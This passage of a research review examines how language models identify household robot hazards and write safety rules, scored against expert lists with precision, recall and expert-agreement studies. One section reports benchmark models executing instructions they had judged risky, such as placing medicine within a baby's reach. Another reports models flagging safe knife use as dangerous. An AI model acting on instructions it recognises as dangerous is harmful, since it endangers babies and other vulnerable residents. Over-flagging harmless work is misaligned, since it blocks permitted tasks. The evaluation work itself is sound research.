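| Chaudhary and colleagues, list and labelled photographs | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| de Marco and colleagues, five-step instructions | 0.56 | 0.72 |

The list more than doubled GPT-4o's recall, and adding the labelled photographs mainly raised its precision. For the other four models, the labelled photographs also raised recall. GPT-4.5 had the highest recall, at 0.86, with a precision of 0.59. A homeowner who typed a plain request would get results closer to the first row than the last, at least with a model of that age.

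The length of the experts' lists may also explain part of the difference between the studies. The 17 professionals listed an average of 7.5 hazards per photograph, while the three safety managers listed about 1.5. A short list probably contains the most obvious hazards, which are easier to find. A therapist's list for a whole home is likely to be long, like the list of 18 hazards in the Japanese home described earlier, so recall against it might be closer to what Chaudhary and colleagues found.

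Some of GPT-4o's errors on the building sites have close parallels at home:

- It labelled an unstable excavation slope as a "physical" risk when the reference had "collapse". The scoring counted this as a miss, although the model had noticed something wrong with the slope.
- It correctly reported a danger of falling, but blamed an uneven surface when the real problem was a missing guardrail. At home, a rule about wet floors would not help a resident who falls because the stairs have no rail.
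- It warned about the lack of guardrails around a folding ladder that a worker was using properly. A model that treats every mat or kettle as a hazard would make the same mistake.
- It reported a missing guardrail on a scaffold that had one, because the picture was too unclear to show it.

de Marco and colleagues found that GPT-4o did best with obvious visual cues, such as an unprotected edge, and much worse with hazards that depend on context, such as poor posture, noise and bad ventilation. They point out that a single picture rarely shows how long someone has been working or what happened beforehand. The same limitation is probably more serious in homes, where so much depends on the resident.

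### What photographs cannot show

Even therapists miss things when they assess a home from pictures. In *Cross-Cultural Adaptation and Reliability of the Home Falls and Accidents Screening Tool*, therapists completed the HOME FAST checklist from photographs and videos, and some said the pictures did not show crucial angles. Outdoor lighting was hard to judge, possibly because the pictures were taken in daylight with the lights on. A model given the same pictures would have the same problem, and might not detect that anything was missing.

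Better photographs would solve some of this, but they would not show a resident's habits. In the Japanese home that Hasegawa and colleagues describe, the raised thresholds and floor cushions looked like tripping hazards. After discussing them, the therapists judged the risk low because the woman always held on to doors and tables as she moved between rooms. A model shown only the cushions might produce a rule to clear the floor. A rule against moving the table might be more important, because a robot that moved it would remove her support.

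The effects of medication are also easy to miss in a photograph, which might show a box of pills but not whether they make the resident dizzy. Some of the woman's medicines can cause dizziness or low blood pressure, although she had neither side effect. The therapist also had a record of her previous falls, and her family answered questions when she could not. She sometimes forgot that she had fallen, so asking her would not always have given the right answer.

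The same room can be more dangerous for a person with poor eyesight. HealthDay's *Link Between Falls and Vision Tied to the Home Environment* (2025) describes a study of 4,648 older adults in which the association between eyesight and falls depended on hazards in the home. A photograph of a mat does not show whether the resident can see its edge.

A written description of the resident can supply some of this information, but a model given one may overlook the room. In *ChatGPT’s Attitude, Knowledge, and Clinical Application in Geriatrics Practice and Education*, ChatGPT read a case about a patient at risk of falling and correctly named six common risk factors, but omitted the home environment. It did recommend changes to the home when later asked how to prevent falls. A household study should therefore give the model pictures of the room and a description of the resident, and ask about each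 explicitly.

Some businesses leave the final judgement to a person. Disability Scoop's *Company Uses AI To Make Homes More Accessible* (2026) describes an app that lets occupational therapists assess homes remotely. The company says AI speeds up the work and helps collect data, but "the software doesn't make clinical decisions".

How a resident moves is harder to put into words, and a still photograph cannot capture it. The therapist in Japan could see it directly, and video can capture some of it. In *Video-Based Fall Risk Assessment Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues gave a small open model 24 evenly spaced frames from a simulated video of a patient at home and compared its answers with experts' evaluations. With short prompts, its answers on seven simple risk factors were correct about 86 percent of the time. With longer prompts, it was also correct on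 two complex factors. It consistently failed on two others that required clinical judgement or were hard to see in the video.

Evenly spaced video frames can also miss a brief stumble. A household robot could watch for longer than any therapist's visit and might detect that the grandmother steadies herself on the table, but only if someone had told it to look for this.

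## Hazard types that models repeat or leave out

A single score for precision or recall can hide large differences between types of hazard. A model could write a dozen rules about spilled soup and none about the medicine beside the bowl, and still match most of an expert's list. Researchers have to score each category separately to find such gaps.

### Scoring by category

The table divides the earlier example of 30 rules and 20 listed hazards into four categories, using the loose matching criterion. The numbers are invented.

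| Category | Hazards listed | Hazards covered | Recall | Rules written | Unmatched rules | Near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spills and scalds | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| Collisions | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Falls | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Poisoning and allergy | 3 | 0 | 0.00 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 30 | 9 | 8 |

Overall recall is still 0.70, but the model covered every scald and collision hazard and missed every poisoning hazard. A near-duplicate is a rule that restates another rule on the same list, so deleting it would not change what the robot may do. For example, "Do not spill soup near the child" and "avoid spilling soup when the child is close" are near-duplicates. They need a separate count because both versions usually match the reference, so neither appears among the unmatched rules.

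These figures are less stable than the overall scores. One extra match would raise recall for poisoning from 0 to 0.33. If the expert had listed no poisoning hazards, recall for that category would be undefined, and the gap in the model's rules would go unnoticed. Text embeddings can fail to distinguish rules that differ only in a distance, so a person should also read any near-duplicates that software finds.

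Measured coverage can also depend on how much the model writes. When Tetteh and colleagues varied only the length of a description, one of their coverage measures rose and fell with the amount the model wrote, and adjusting for that amount removed most of the difference. In the analysis of their own tool, the model could mark an entry as not applicable, but it filled in all 156. All the entries may have been applicable, or the model may have filled them in regardless.

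### Generic hazards

A generic hazard fits almost any errand, such as slipping or bumping into someone. *ARGOS* offers the most direct evidence that models repeat generic hazards in household tasks, because its models had to write hazards themselves instead of recognising them in a picture.

The researchers wrote 48 household scenarios involving vulnerable people, difficult surroundings such as steam or dim light, and risky objects such as sharp tools and hot liquids. Their method expanded these into 365 more specific hazard scenarios. DeepSeek-V3.2 did most of the writing, and the researchers repeated the hazard-writing stage with GPT-4o. They compared three prompting methods:

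- Plain: the model received the scenario and the robot's specifications, and described how a hazard could occur.
- Step by step: the model first listed the people and objects and their weaknesses, then simulated the task one small action at a time, and finally predicted the consequences.
- Attributes: the system supplied physical facts about the people, task and surroundings, and the model had to work out how they could combine to cause harm.

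Three reviewers with technical backgrounds in safety-critical systems scored 108 of the resulting hazard scenarios from 1 to 10, without knowing which method produced each one. A model judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored them on the same criteria.

| Method | Physical realism, reviewers | Physical realism, judge | Rare risks, reviewers | Rare risks, judge | Use for writing requirements, reviewers | Use for writing requirements, judge |
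|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.97 | 8.88 | 6.43 | 6.24 | 6.49 | 7.21 |
| Step by step | 7.34 | 8.84 | 5.29 | 6.66 | 5.46 | 7.45 |
| Attributes | 7.94 | 9.46 | 7.26 | 8.56 | 7.34 | 8.91 |

The reviewers found the hazards from the step-by-step prompt more realistic than those from the plain prompt but less likely to reveal a rare risk. In a hot-water delivery task, the step-by-step prompt produced variations of "slipping risk" six times, at different stages of the errand. The reviewers labelled this kind of output "Correct Nonsense" because each warning was true but the later ones added nothing.

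Dividing an errand into small actions probably encourages models to repeat the same hazard. The robot could slip while it picks up the cup, crosses the room or hands the cup over, so the same answer fits every step. Smaller questions helped in the robot arm study and in the STPA of car brakes, but there each question concerned a different object or a different stage of the analysis. A household study could similarly ask about each type of failure instead of each step.

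The model judge appears not to have penalized the repetition, since it scored the step-by-step hazards above the plain ones for rare risks. Across the full set of scenarios, however, it scored the step-by-step hazards lower, at 6.57 against 6.73 for the plain ones with DeepSeek-V3.2, and 5.35 against 6.51 with GPT-4o. The judge's scores were about 1.5 points higher than the reviewers' on average, but the smaller sample alone can't show that it favors repetitive answers.

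The reviewers' preference is also uncertain. Their scores varied widely, with standard deviations of about 2.5 points. If each method supplied 36 of the 108 scenarios and the scenarios were independent, the 1.14-point gap between the plain and step-by-step prompts would be about 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The paper announces an analysis of reviewer agreement but gives no figure.

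In a scenario about a mother fetching disinfectant, the step-by-step accounts often turned into ordinary slips and falls. Text embeddings also showed that, across all the scenarios, the step-by-step accounts moved away from the original task in more similar directions than the attribute-based ones did (0.137 against 0.008, where 0 means unrelated directions). However, the step-by-step hazards scored very slightly higher on another measure of variety. The evidence for repetition in household tasks comes from one study, and the count of six comes from one task.

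### Coupled hazards

A coupled hazard arises only when two or more conditions occur together. *ARGOS* illustrates this with almost the same errand as the one used here, a robot delivering hot soup while a child is playing. The attribute method analyses it in five steps:

1. Software picks out the important terms in the instruction, such as "child" and "delivery".
2. It looks up each term in a rule base that experts prepared, and accepts entries with an embedding similarity above 0.7. The entry for a child gives a height of 80 to 120 centimetres and the ability to accelerate sideways at more than 2 metres per second squared within 0.3 seconds. The entry for delivery says that the gripper must reach the recipient precisely and let go at the right moment.
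3. The prompt asks for an accident that needs both factors and would be impossible if either were absent.
4. The model answers that the child darts sideways, the robot makes an emergency stop, and the sudden stop throws soup over the child.
5. In a second stage, the model turns this hazard into a safety requirement, using the robot's specifications and passages from standards such as ISO 13482. The requirement limits how hard the robot may brake when it carries something hot and might hit someone.

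The emergency stop normally protects people, but here it causes the scald. A rule such as "stop at once if a child comes close" would match the collision hazard on an engineer's list but make the scald more likely. Scoring each hazard separately would not reveal this conflict.

The new requirement to brake gently also lengthens the robot's stopping distance. A robot moving at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v² ÷ 2a to stop. For illustration, a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second would stop within 8 centimetres if it braked at 4 metres per second squared, but would need 32 centimetres at 1 metre per second squared. Gentle braking therefore has to come with a lower speed or more distance from the child. A model that wrote only the braking rule would reduce the risk of a spill but increase the risk of a collision.

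In a second example, a robot handles a rose near a balloon. Without the supplied attributes, the model limited the robot's speed to less than 0.1 metres per second, although a thorn can burst a balloon even at low speed. With them, the model limited the force at the end of the robot's arm to account for the thorns. A scorer who required only the same cause and harm could accept either rule.

Supplying attributes raised the reviewers' score for rare risks from 6.43 with the plain prompt to 7.26. On the same assumptions as before, that gap is only about 1.5 times its standard error. The model judge's scores for the full set are stronger evidence of an improvement, with gains of about 1.5 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.4 for GPT-4o.

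But the test favoured the attribute method. The judge's scoring guide reserves 8 to 10 points for rare risks with features such as several interacting factors, and the attribute prompt requires that kind of hazard. The other two prompts told the model to explain how "the two factors" combined but never supplied any factors. Experts wrote the rule base, so some of the gain reflects their knowledge and not the model's. The method's designers also chose the scenarios and the scoring criteria.

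The reviewers rated hazards but did not compare them with an expert list, so the study can't measure recall. Its prompts also told the model not to introduce any object that the scenario didn't mention or the task didn't require. A model that suggested a loose mat on the way to the table would have broken this rule and lost points for realism. The results therefore show how well a model can analyse things mentioned in the scenario, such as the child and the soup, but not whether it would identify unmentioned hazards such as the mat.

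If models have difficulty with interacting conditions, that would fit the low causal-chain scores in SAFARI, where Wu and colleagues name omitted context as a main source of error. However, so far only *ARGOS* supports the claim that physical attributes help models find coupled household hazards.

The same study suggests that safety standards are a poor substitute for such attributes. The model judge also scored how well the final safety requirements covered the physical risks:

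| Information added to the prompt | Coverage of physical risks, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 6.96 |
| Passages from standards | 7.00 |
| Physical attributes | 7.71 |
| Both | 7.81 |

The passages made almost no difference on their own. A standard may list hot loads as something a robot's designer should consider, without describing what happens to a bowl of soup when the robot brakes.

### Poisoning and other hidden hazards

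A hidden hazard is one that neither an object's appearance nor the wording of an order reveals. Poisoning is often a hidden hazard, since a closed bottle of tablets looks harmless. Two studies found that models did worst on poisoning, although neither asked them to write robot safety rules.

*RECALL-MM* (Bolanos, Ataei and colleagues, 2025) used 6,874 product recalls that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission published between 2000 and 2024. GPT-4o described each product from its photograph. A language model then read only the description and chose every hazard that might apply from a fixed list of categories. These choices were compared with the single hazard category that GPT-4o had assigned to each recall from the recall records. On a sample, the categories GPT-4o assigned agreed closely with the majority of three human annotators (kappa 0.91).

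For each category, Bolanos and colleagues calculated the share of products for which the model's choices included the right hazard. This is the same as recall in the statistical sense, and the results varied widely:

| Hazard behind the product recall | Share the model included |
|---|---|
| Choking, crash | Above 0.90 for each |
| Impact | 0.87 |
| Falling | 0.85 |
| Fire | 0.74 |
| Cuts | 0.65 |
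| Burns | 0.59 |
| Poisoning | 0.32 |

The model rarely chose poisoning for children's toys, although the data contain many toys that companies recalled for that reason.

The high scores are hard to interpret because the measure does not penalise extra answers. The model may have scored high on choking because it recognised small parts, or because it chose choking for almost anything a child might pick up. The low score for poisoning is more informative, because the model could have added poisoning without penalty and usually didn't.

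Even so, the model may have contained the information that toys can be poisonous. A description of a toy's shape and colour doesn't mention lead in the paint, and a person reading it might have missed the danger too. Bolanos and colleagues point out that consumers often judge safety by appearance. A household robot might need a label reader or a list of the chemicals in the home, which no prompt could replace.

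The November 2026 benchmark *Look Before You Jump In* found a similar weakness in much newer models with a different kind of test. Twelve models controlled a simulated robot arm in 91 hazardous household scenes, each with three versions of the instruction. The benchmark recorded whether the model refused because of the danger, whether the robot reached a harmful state, and whether the model's short written thoughts named the harm.

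| Hazard category | Scenes | Named the harm | Refused | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 10 | 50.6% | 54.7% | 8.6% |
| Heat contact | 16 | 41.3% | 41.3% | 29.5% |
| Collision and falling objects | 19 | 32–35% | 32.7% | 29.8% |
| Fire | 11 | 32–35% | 27.3% | 28.3% |
| Property damage | 10 | 18.6% | 18.9% | 43.6% |
| Poisoning | 25 | 7.8% | 6.7% | 61.1% |

The poisoning tasks involved putting a closed medicine bottle or a cleaning product beside food, or within reach of a baby or kitten. Some of the most capable models did very badly on these tasks. GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 94.7 percent of the poisoning episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 in 74.7 percent, although neither caused harm in the heat scenes.

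The harm rates partly reflect how difficult the movements are, since pushing a screwdriver into a socket takes more precision than putting a bottle beside a plate. The share of episodes in which a model named the harm better indicates what it noticed, and that share is also lowest for poisoning.

Models often recognise the danger when asked about it. GPT-6 Astra judged 89 percent of the 273 hazardous instructions risky when it only had to answer yes or no. When it controlled the robot, it caused harm in 71 of the 75 cases involving poisoning. It had misjudged only 30 of the 273 instructions, so in at least 41 of those 71 cases it carried out an instruction it had judged risky.

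Writing rules before an errand differs from both of these tasks. The question "is this risky?" prompts the model to look for danger, while an order to move a bottle does not. A request for safety rules also prompts the model to look for danger, but without directing its attention to the bottle. The rate at which a model would write "keep medicine away from the baby" could fall anywhere between the two results.

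Attention to generic hazards can also lead a model to miss hidden ones. Claude Fable 5.2 placed medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby", which guarded against a collision but left the medicine within the baby's reach. In about two thirds of the episodes where this model caused harm, its written thoughts showed that it had noticed some danger. A rule set with the same weakness might include several sensible rules about the baby but none about keeping medicine out of reach.

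The models also caused harm more often when the original instruction sounded ordinary and only the picture showed the danger (49.7 percent of episodes) than when the words alone revealed it (25.2 percent). They were more likely to overlook a hazard when no person or animal was at risk. In 70 percent of the harmful episodes of that kind, the model mentioned neither the hazard nor the object in danger, compared with 15 to 17 percent when babies or kittens were at risk. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models detect unsafe robot actions in 438 household cases, also reports that they often miss objects critical to the danger.

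*Look Before You Jump In* started with 57 types of hazard and kept 17, leaving out those that a robot arm could not cause or the simulator could not show. Its results include no hygiene hazards because the simulator could not show dirt on a surface. It also could not simulate gas leaks or chemical burns.

Other benchmarks have similar gaps. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft formal safety rules from a collection of vetted documents and cite the exact sentences behind each rule. A human expert then accepted, corrected or rejected the drafts. The process produced 92 approved rules in two days, including rules for chemical and food hazards that existing benchmarks had missed. This is closer to rule writing than the two poisoning studies, but the final list also depends on the expert and the source documents. The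 study shows that a model with good sources can help write rules about these hazards, but it doesn't show whether the model would produce such rules without them.

### False alarms about knives

Models can also warn about a dangerous object when nobody is in danger. In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave ten general-purpose models the camera views, the robot's position and the commands for roughly its next second of movement, and asked them to estimate the probability that the movement would cause a hazardous event. The researchers determined the correct answers by having a simulated robot carry out the commands.

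In 21 of the 300 questions, the robot was cutting a vegetable beside a person. The cut was the same in all 21, but the person's hand was on the cutting board in the 7 hazardous questions and away from it in the 14 safe ones. Eight of the ten models detected all seven hazards, but seven of those eight also flagged at least 86 percent of the safe scenes. Five flagged every scene, which suggests that they were reacting to the knife and not to the position of the hand. The eighth model, Gemini 4 Argon, flagged only two safe scenes.

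All eight models had perfect recall, so reporting only recall would have hidden the fact that five of them flagged every cut. Those five had a precision of 0.33 (7 of 21), and their answers did not distinguish dangerous cuts from safe ones.

Most of the same models made the opposite error and missed hazards when the robot was hanging a mug on a rack. In seven of these questions, the mug's body hit a post of the rack. Seven models detected none of these contacts, including GPT-6.1 Sol, which had flagged every knife scene. The two models that detected the most contacts also raised false alarms in well over half of the safe hangings. A score averaged over the knife and mug scenes would hide these opposite errors.

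The knife result comes from one study with only 21 questions of this kind, and the researchers designed the test to compare the models with a detector they had trained themselves. The models had to predict contact within about a second, which is a narrower task than judging whether the arrangement is wise. Some safety engineers might want a warning whenever a robot uses a knife beside a person, even if the person's hand is well away from the board.

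*CAPSafe* found a milder version of the problem in a larger test, which used text descriptions of 500 safe and 500 unsafe combinations of an action and a household scene. Whether an action was safe could depend on a detail, such as whether the stove burner the robot was about to wipe was hot.

| Model | Unsafe actions detected | Safe actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 22.7% |
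| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 10.4% |

False alarms are therefore not limited to knives or pictures, but their rate varies widely between models. Qwen3-32B missed more of the unsafe actions than Gemini 3 Pro but raised far fewer false alarms, which gave it the highest overall accuracy of the nine models tested.

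Both studies test whether a model can recognise a hazard, so they can't show how it would word a rule. If a model wrote rules in the same way, it might produce "do not use a knife when a person is nearby". That rule would match the hazard on an expert's list, but like the extra constraints in the robot arm study, it would also restrict harmless work, such as slicing carrots while the grandmother sits at the other end of the table. "Stop cutting if a hand is on the board" would match the same hazard and let the robot keep slicing in that case.

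## Whether experts agree with one another

Precision and recall depend on the reference list, and another expert might have written a different one. Suppose a second safety engineer analyses the soup errand without seeing the first engineer's list of 20 hazards. The second engineer lists 18 hazards, 12 of which are also on the first list. Scored the same way as the model, the second engineer has a recall of 12 ÷ 20, or 0.60, and a precision of 12 ÷ 18, or 0.67. The model in the earlier example scored 0.70 on both.

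Agreement between experts helps readers interpret a model's score. A recall of 70 percent is poor if experts usually find 95 percent of each other's hazards, but quite good if they find only 60 percent.

### Therapists working from a checklist

Agreement should be easiest with a checklist, because every assessor considers the same items. Swenor, Yonge and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Home Environment Assessment for the Visually Impaired (HEAVI)*, tested a checklist of fall hazards in 20 homes in the Baltimore and Washington area. Its 73 items, some of which applied to several rooms, covered 185 possible hazards per home. An occupational therapist and two eye-research technicians assessed each home independently. The technicians had no experience of home assessment, but the therapist had trained them and discussed two practice homes with them.

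The three assessors agreed much better on totals than on individual items. Swenor and colleagues measured agreement on items with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works with more than two assessors. They measured agreement on totals with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the assessors' counts agree perfectly.

| Level | What the assessors had to agree on | Result |
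|---|---|---|
| Item | How many rooms had a particular hazard | Alpha of 0.40 or less for 25 of 73 items |
| Room | How many hazards a room had | From 0.43 (dining room) to 0.91 (entrance) |
| Home | How many hazards the home had | 0.83 |

The room and home results probably overstate agreement. Swenor and colleagues first dropped the 25 items with poor agreement and three others, which left 119 possible hazards per home. They then measured agreement on the remaining items in the same 20 homes where they had found the poor agreement.

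The therapist found an average of 35.7 hazards per home, and the two technicians found averages of 33.2 and 32.3. But in a single home, the therapist's count could be anywhere from about 7 below the first technician's to 12 above it. The study compared only the number of hazards, so two assessors could agree on the total while marking different hazards.

Some of the items with the poorest agreement are especially relevant to a household robot:

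| Item | Alpha for all three assessors |
|---|---|
| Number of handrails | 0.89 |
| Width of the stairs | 0.81 |
| Height of door thresholds | 0.73 |
| Unsecured or curling rugs | 0.68 |
| Objects in a pathway | 0.40 |
| Loose cords on the floor | 0.28 |
| Walkway narrowed by furniture or obstacles | 0.15 |
| Slippery floor | 0.01 |

Assessors can count handrails and measure stairs, but they have to judge whether a chair narrows a walkway too much. A robot can affect that second kind of hazard by moving a chair or leaving a box in the hall, but it can't change the width of the stairs. The reference may therefore be least reliable for the hazards that a robot's rules could do most to prevent. When a hazard is rare, though, one or two disagreements can lower alpha a lot, so some of these items may be less contentious than they look.

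Swenor and colleagues had only one therapist, so their study can't show whether two therapists would agree. *Cross-Cultural Adaptation and Reliability of the Home Falls and Accidents Screening Tool* involved twenty occupational therapists. In Malaysia, the lead researcher visited stroke survivors at home and completed the 25-item HOME FAST checklist. The therapists then assessed ten of the homes from videos and photographs, and the study compared their 41 assessments with the results of the visits.

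Overall agreement on Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance, was 0.91 for both videos and photographs. However, the therapists' answers on individual items matched those from the visit only 54 to 93 percent of the time with videos and 46 to 95 percent with photographs. A figure corrected for chance should be no higher than the raw agreement, but for slippery floors in photographs the raw agreement was 54 percent and the AC1 was 0.90. These can't both be right if they describe the same answers and the AC1 was calculated with the standard formula.

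The total scores also suggest weaker agreement than 0.91. Scores from videos had a correlation of 0.48 with scores from the visits, and scores from photographs had a correlation of 0.34.

Some of the disagreement may come from the pictures rather than the therapists, because pictures can hide hazards. But when eighteen of the therapists assessed the same material again 18 to 76 days later, their answers about loose mats in the videos matched their earlier ones only 76 percent of the time. A model that perfectly reproduced a therapist's first answers about the mats would therefore disagree with about a quarter of the same therapist's second answers.

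Residents and therapists can disagree even more. In Adelaide, 61 people aged 60 or over assessed their own homes with an 89-question tool on a tablet. An occupational therapist walked through each home with them and answered the same questions separately. Their answers matched in every home on the height of kitchen worktops, but in only 44 percent of homes on whether the chairs in the main living room were easy to get in and out of.

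The therapist was consistently stricter than the residents, judging the front steps unsuitable in 17 homes and the hallway floor coverings unsafe in 13, while no resident reported either problem. Residents did not report any hazard more often than the therapist did.

The residents and the therapist may both have had good reasons. Almost all the residents were free of disability, and many considered the height of their toilet manageable for now, whereas a therapist may be thinking about how they will manage in ten years. If a model had warned about the floor coverings in those 13 hallways, the therapist would have agreed with every warning and the residents with none. Researchers therefore have to decide whose judgement to use, and whether the rules should suit the resident's present or future abilities.

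### Engineers working without a checklist

Safety engineers usually have a method but no fixed list of items, so their results could vary more. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) defines repeatability as whether different analysts get the same results when they apply the same method to the same system. It suggests testing this by having several analysts work independently and comparing their unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, but it does not run the test.

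*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which uses STPA and two related methods, acknowledges that different analysts would plausibly produce different hazard sets from the same sources. It treats this as normal for such methods, which aim to make analysts' judgements open to checking rather than eliminate them. That is a reasonable defence of the methods, but the variation makes it harder to justify using one analyst's list as the reference standard.

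No published study appears to have had independent teams of engineers analyse the same household robot. The closest test took place in hospitals. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe two teams of healthcare staff in the same English hospital trust. Each team carried out a failure mode and effects analysis of how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, summarises how far the two analyses overlapped:

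| | First team | Second team | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | About 50 | About 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |

Each team found only about a third of the other's failures, and the two teams did not agree on the five most important ones. The recommendations are the part most like safety rules, and the first team matched 9 of the second team's 39, a recall of 0.23. A model with that score would look very poor, even though it would have done as well as a team of professionals.

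The teams were not safety engineers, and giving antibiotics involves more people and steps than carrying soup. Two robot engineers might agree more often, especially if they used the same guide words and description of the home.

Experts can also disagree about a list they have all been given. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a facilitator at a UK radiotherapy centre sent colleagues 34 possible failures to score for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. For 17 of the failures, at least one score varied by more than five points on a ten-point scale. The group then met, agreed on the scores, removed two failures and added four. The final list of 36 does not show how much they had disagreed.

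Language models are much more consistent when they repeat a task. Tetteh and colleagues ran models from four vendors three times each on three hardware systems. In 11 of the 12 combinations of vendor and system, the number of unsafe control actions had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 12 percent or less. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave exactly the same results every time, though a consistent model can still leave out the same hazard on every run.

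### How a gap in the list becomes a false alarm

If an expert list omits a real hazard, a rule that prevents that hazard matches nothing on the list and lowers the model's precision. This effect could be large. For MIRAS, the robot that helps patients stand up, a safety analyst and robotics experts identified six hazards in a workshop. The later analysis in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* found those six and ten more, including the risk that the robot could get in the way of medical staff during an emergency.

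A model that listed all 16 hazards would have perfect recall against the workshop's list but a precision of 6 ÷ 16, or 0.38. The same output would have a precision of 1.00 against the later list.

The later list also has gaps, some of them deliberate. It covers hazards that arise from the robot's tasks and leaves out electrocution and explosion, which machinery standards already address. A model's rule about electric shock would therefore still look like a false alarm when compared with this list.

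Even the total of 16 depends on how finely the analyst divided the hazards. The list separates a fall caused by the robot from a fall with another cause, although the patient hits the floor in both. According to the study, "hazard" can refer to either a cause or a consequence, and choosing the right level of detail takes considerable expertise.

Gaps in expert work have also affected a model's published score. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) took five examples from Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook*. For each pair of a hazard and a loss (an outcome the analysis aims to prevent, such as an injury), they asked a language model whether the two should be linked. They scored its answers against the handbook's links.

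| Example | Pairs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plant | 16 | 78.6% | 100% |
| Aircraft | 14 | 100% | 100% |
| Radiation therapy | 16 | 50.0% | 100% |
| Military aviation | 21 | 90.4% | 100% |
| Automotive | 8 | 100% | 100% |

In the radiation therapy example, the model proposed eight links, only four of which were in the handbook. Raeisdanaei and colleagues examined the model's extra links and thought the handbook should have included several of them. For example, the model linked the hazard that someone other than the patient is unnecessarily exposed to radiation with the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient during treatment", but the handbook did not. Accepting that link would raise precision from 4 ÷ 8 to 5 ÷ 8.

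The handbook's examples are meant to teach the method, so Leveson and Thomas may not have tried to include every link. The model's perfect recall is also less impressive than it looks, because the military aviation figures are possible only if the model linked all 21 pairs, and linking every pair guarantees perfect recall.

### Letting experts review the unmatched rules

Adjudication can correct these gaps after scoring. In the worked example, 9 of the model's 30 rules matched nothing on the engineer's list. Suppose other experts review these nine and decide that five address real hazards and four are pointless. If each of the five addresses a different hazard, the reference list grows from 20 hazards to 25.

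| | Before adjudication | After adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Model's precision | 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70 | 26 ÷ 30 = 0.87 |
| Model's recall | 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70 | 19 ÷ 25 = 0.76 |
| Engineer's recall | 20 ÷ 20 = 1.00 | 20 ÷ 25 = 0.80 |

Before adjudication, the engineer has perfect recall by definition, because the engineer's list is the reference. After adjudication, the model covers 19 of the hazards and the engineer covers 20.

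Reviewing only the unmatched rules can raise the model's precision but never lower it. A fairer review would also include the matched rules and the engineer's own hazards, without telling the reviewers who wrote what. The reviewers might then reject some of the engineer's entries, as the radiotherapy group did when it removed two failures. Raeisdanaei and colleagues knew that the extra links they reviewed came from their own system, which may have made them more generous.

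Adjudication can add hazards that the model found and the engineer missed, but not hazards that both missed.

### Estimating what nobody listed

The overlap between two independent lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards are missing from both. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them and counting how many marked fish are in the next catch.

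In the soup example, the second engineer found 12 of the first engineer's 20 hazards, or 60 percent. If the second engineer also found 60 percent of all the hazards in the home, the 18 on the second list are 60 percent of the total:

total ≈ 20 × 18 ÷ 12 = 30

The two lists contain 26 different hazards between them (20 + 18 − 12), so about four are missing from both. The estimate changes quickly with the number of shared hazards:

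| Hazards on both lists | Different hazards listed | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| 12 | 26 | 30 | 4 |
| 15 | 23 | 24 | 1 |

The matching criterion therefore affects this estimate too. If only 8 of the 12 shared hazards counted as matches under a strict criterion, the estimate would rise from 30 to 45, even though the engineers' lists were unchanged.

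The formula also assumes that finding a hazard on one list makes it no more or less likely to be on the other. Experts with similar training tend to notice the same obvious hazards and overlook the same obscure ones, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose the home has 40 hazards, but 10 of them appear only at night and both engineers visit during the day. They can list only the other 30, so the formula would still give about 30.

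Experts with different jobs cause the opposite error. An engineer who lists 20 hazards and a therapist who lists 18 might share only two, because one studies the robot and the other studies the resident. The formula would then give 180 hazards, a figure that reflects the difference between their jobs more than the hazards in the home. It is better to compare two engineers, or two therapists, and estimate each kind of hazard separately.

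For the hospital teams, the formula gives a total of about 147 failures (50 × 50 ÷ 17). The teams listed 83 different failures between them, so about 64 would be missing. Shebl and colleagues checked the trust's incident reports on the same two antibiotics for failures the teams had missed. Of 22 relevant incidents, 9 were of types that neither team had identified, and 7 of those 9 were omitted doses, a fairly obvious type of failure.

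Shebl and colleagues also invited 56 staff who had not taken part to comment on the analysis. Only three replied, but one, a consultant, pointed out that it omitted checking for allergies and recording the patient's age and weight. Asking someone outside the original teams may be more useful for finding what they all missed than making another estimate of how much they missed.

The MIRAS lists show that the formula can underestimate the number of hazards. The workshop found 6 hazards, and the later analysis found those 6 and 10 more. The estimated total is therefore 6 × 16 ÷ 6, or 16, which suggests that nothing is missing, but neither list includes electrocution. The later analyst may also have known the workshop's findings, which would mean the lists were not independent. Repeated runs of the same model would cause a similar problem, because nearly identical lists always look almost complete.

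### Whether there is one correct list

The overlap estimate treats hazards like fish in a lake, with a definite number waiting for someone to find them. Siddique argues that safety analysis has no single ground truth of this kind, for three reasons:

- The right answer depends on context, as the earlier example of the robot arm illustrates.
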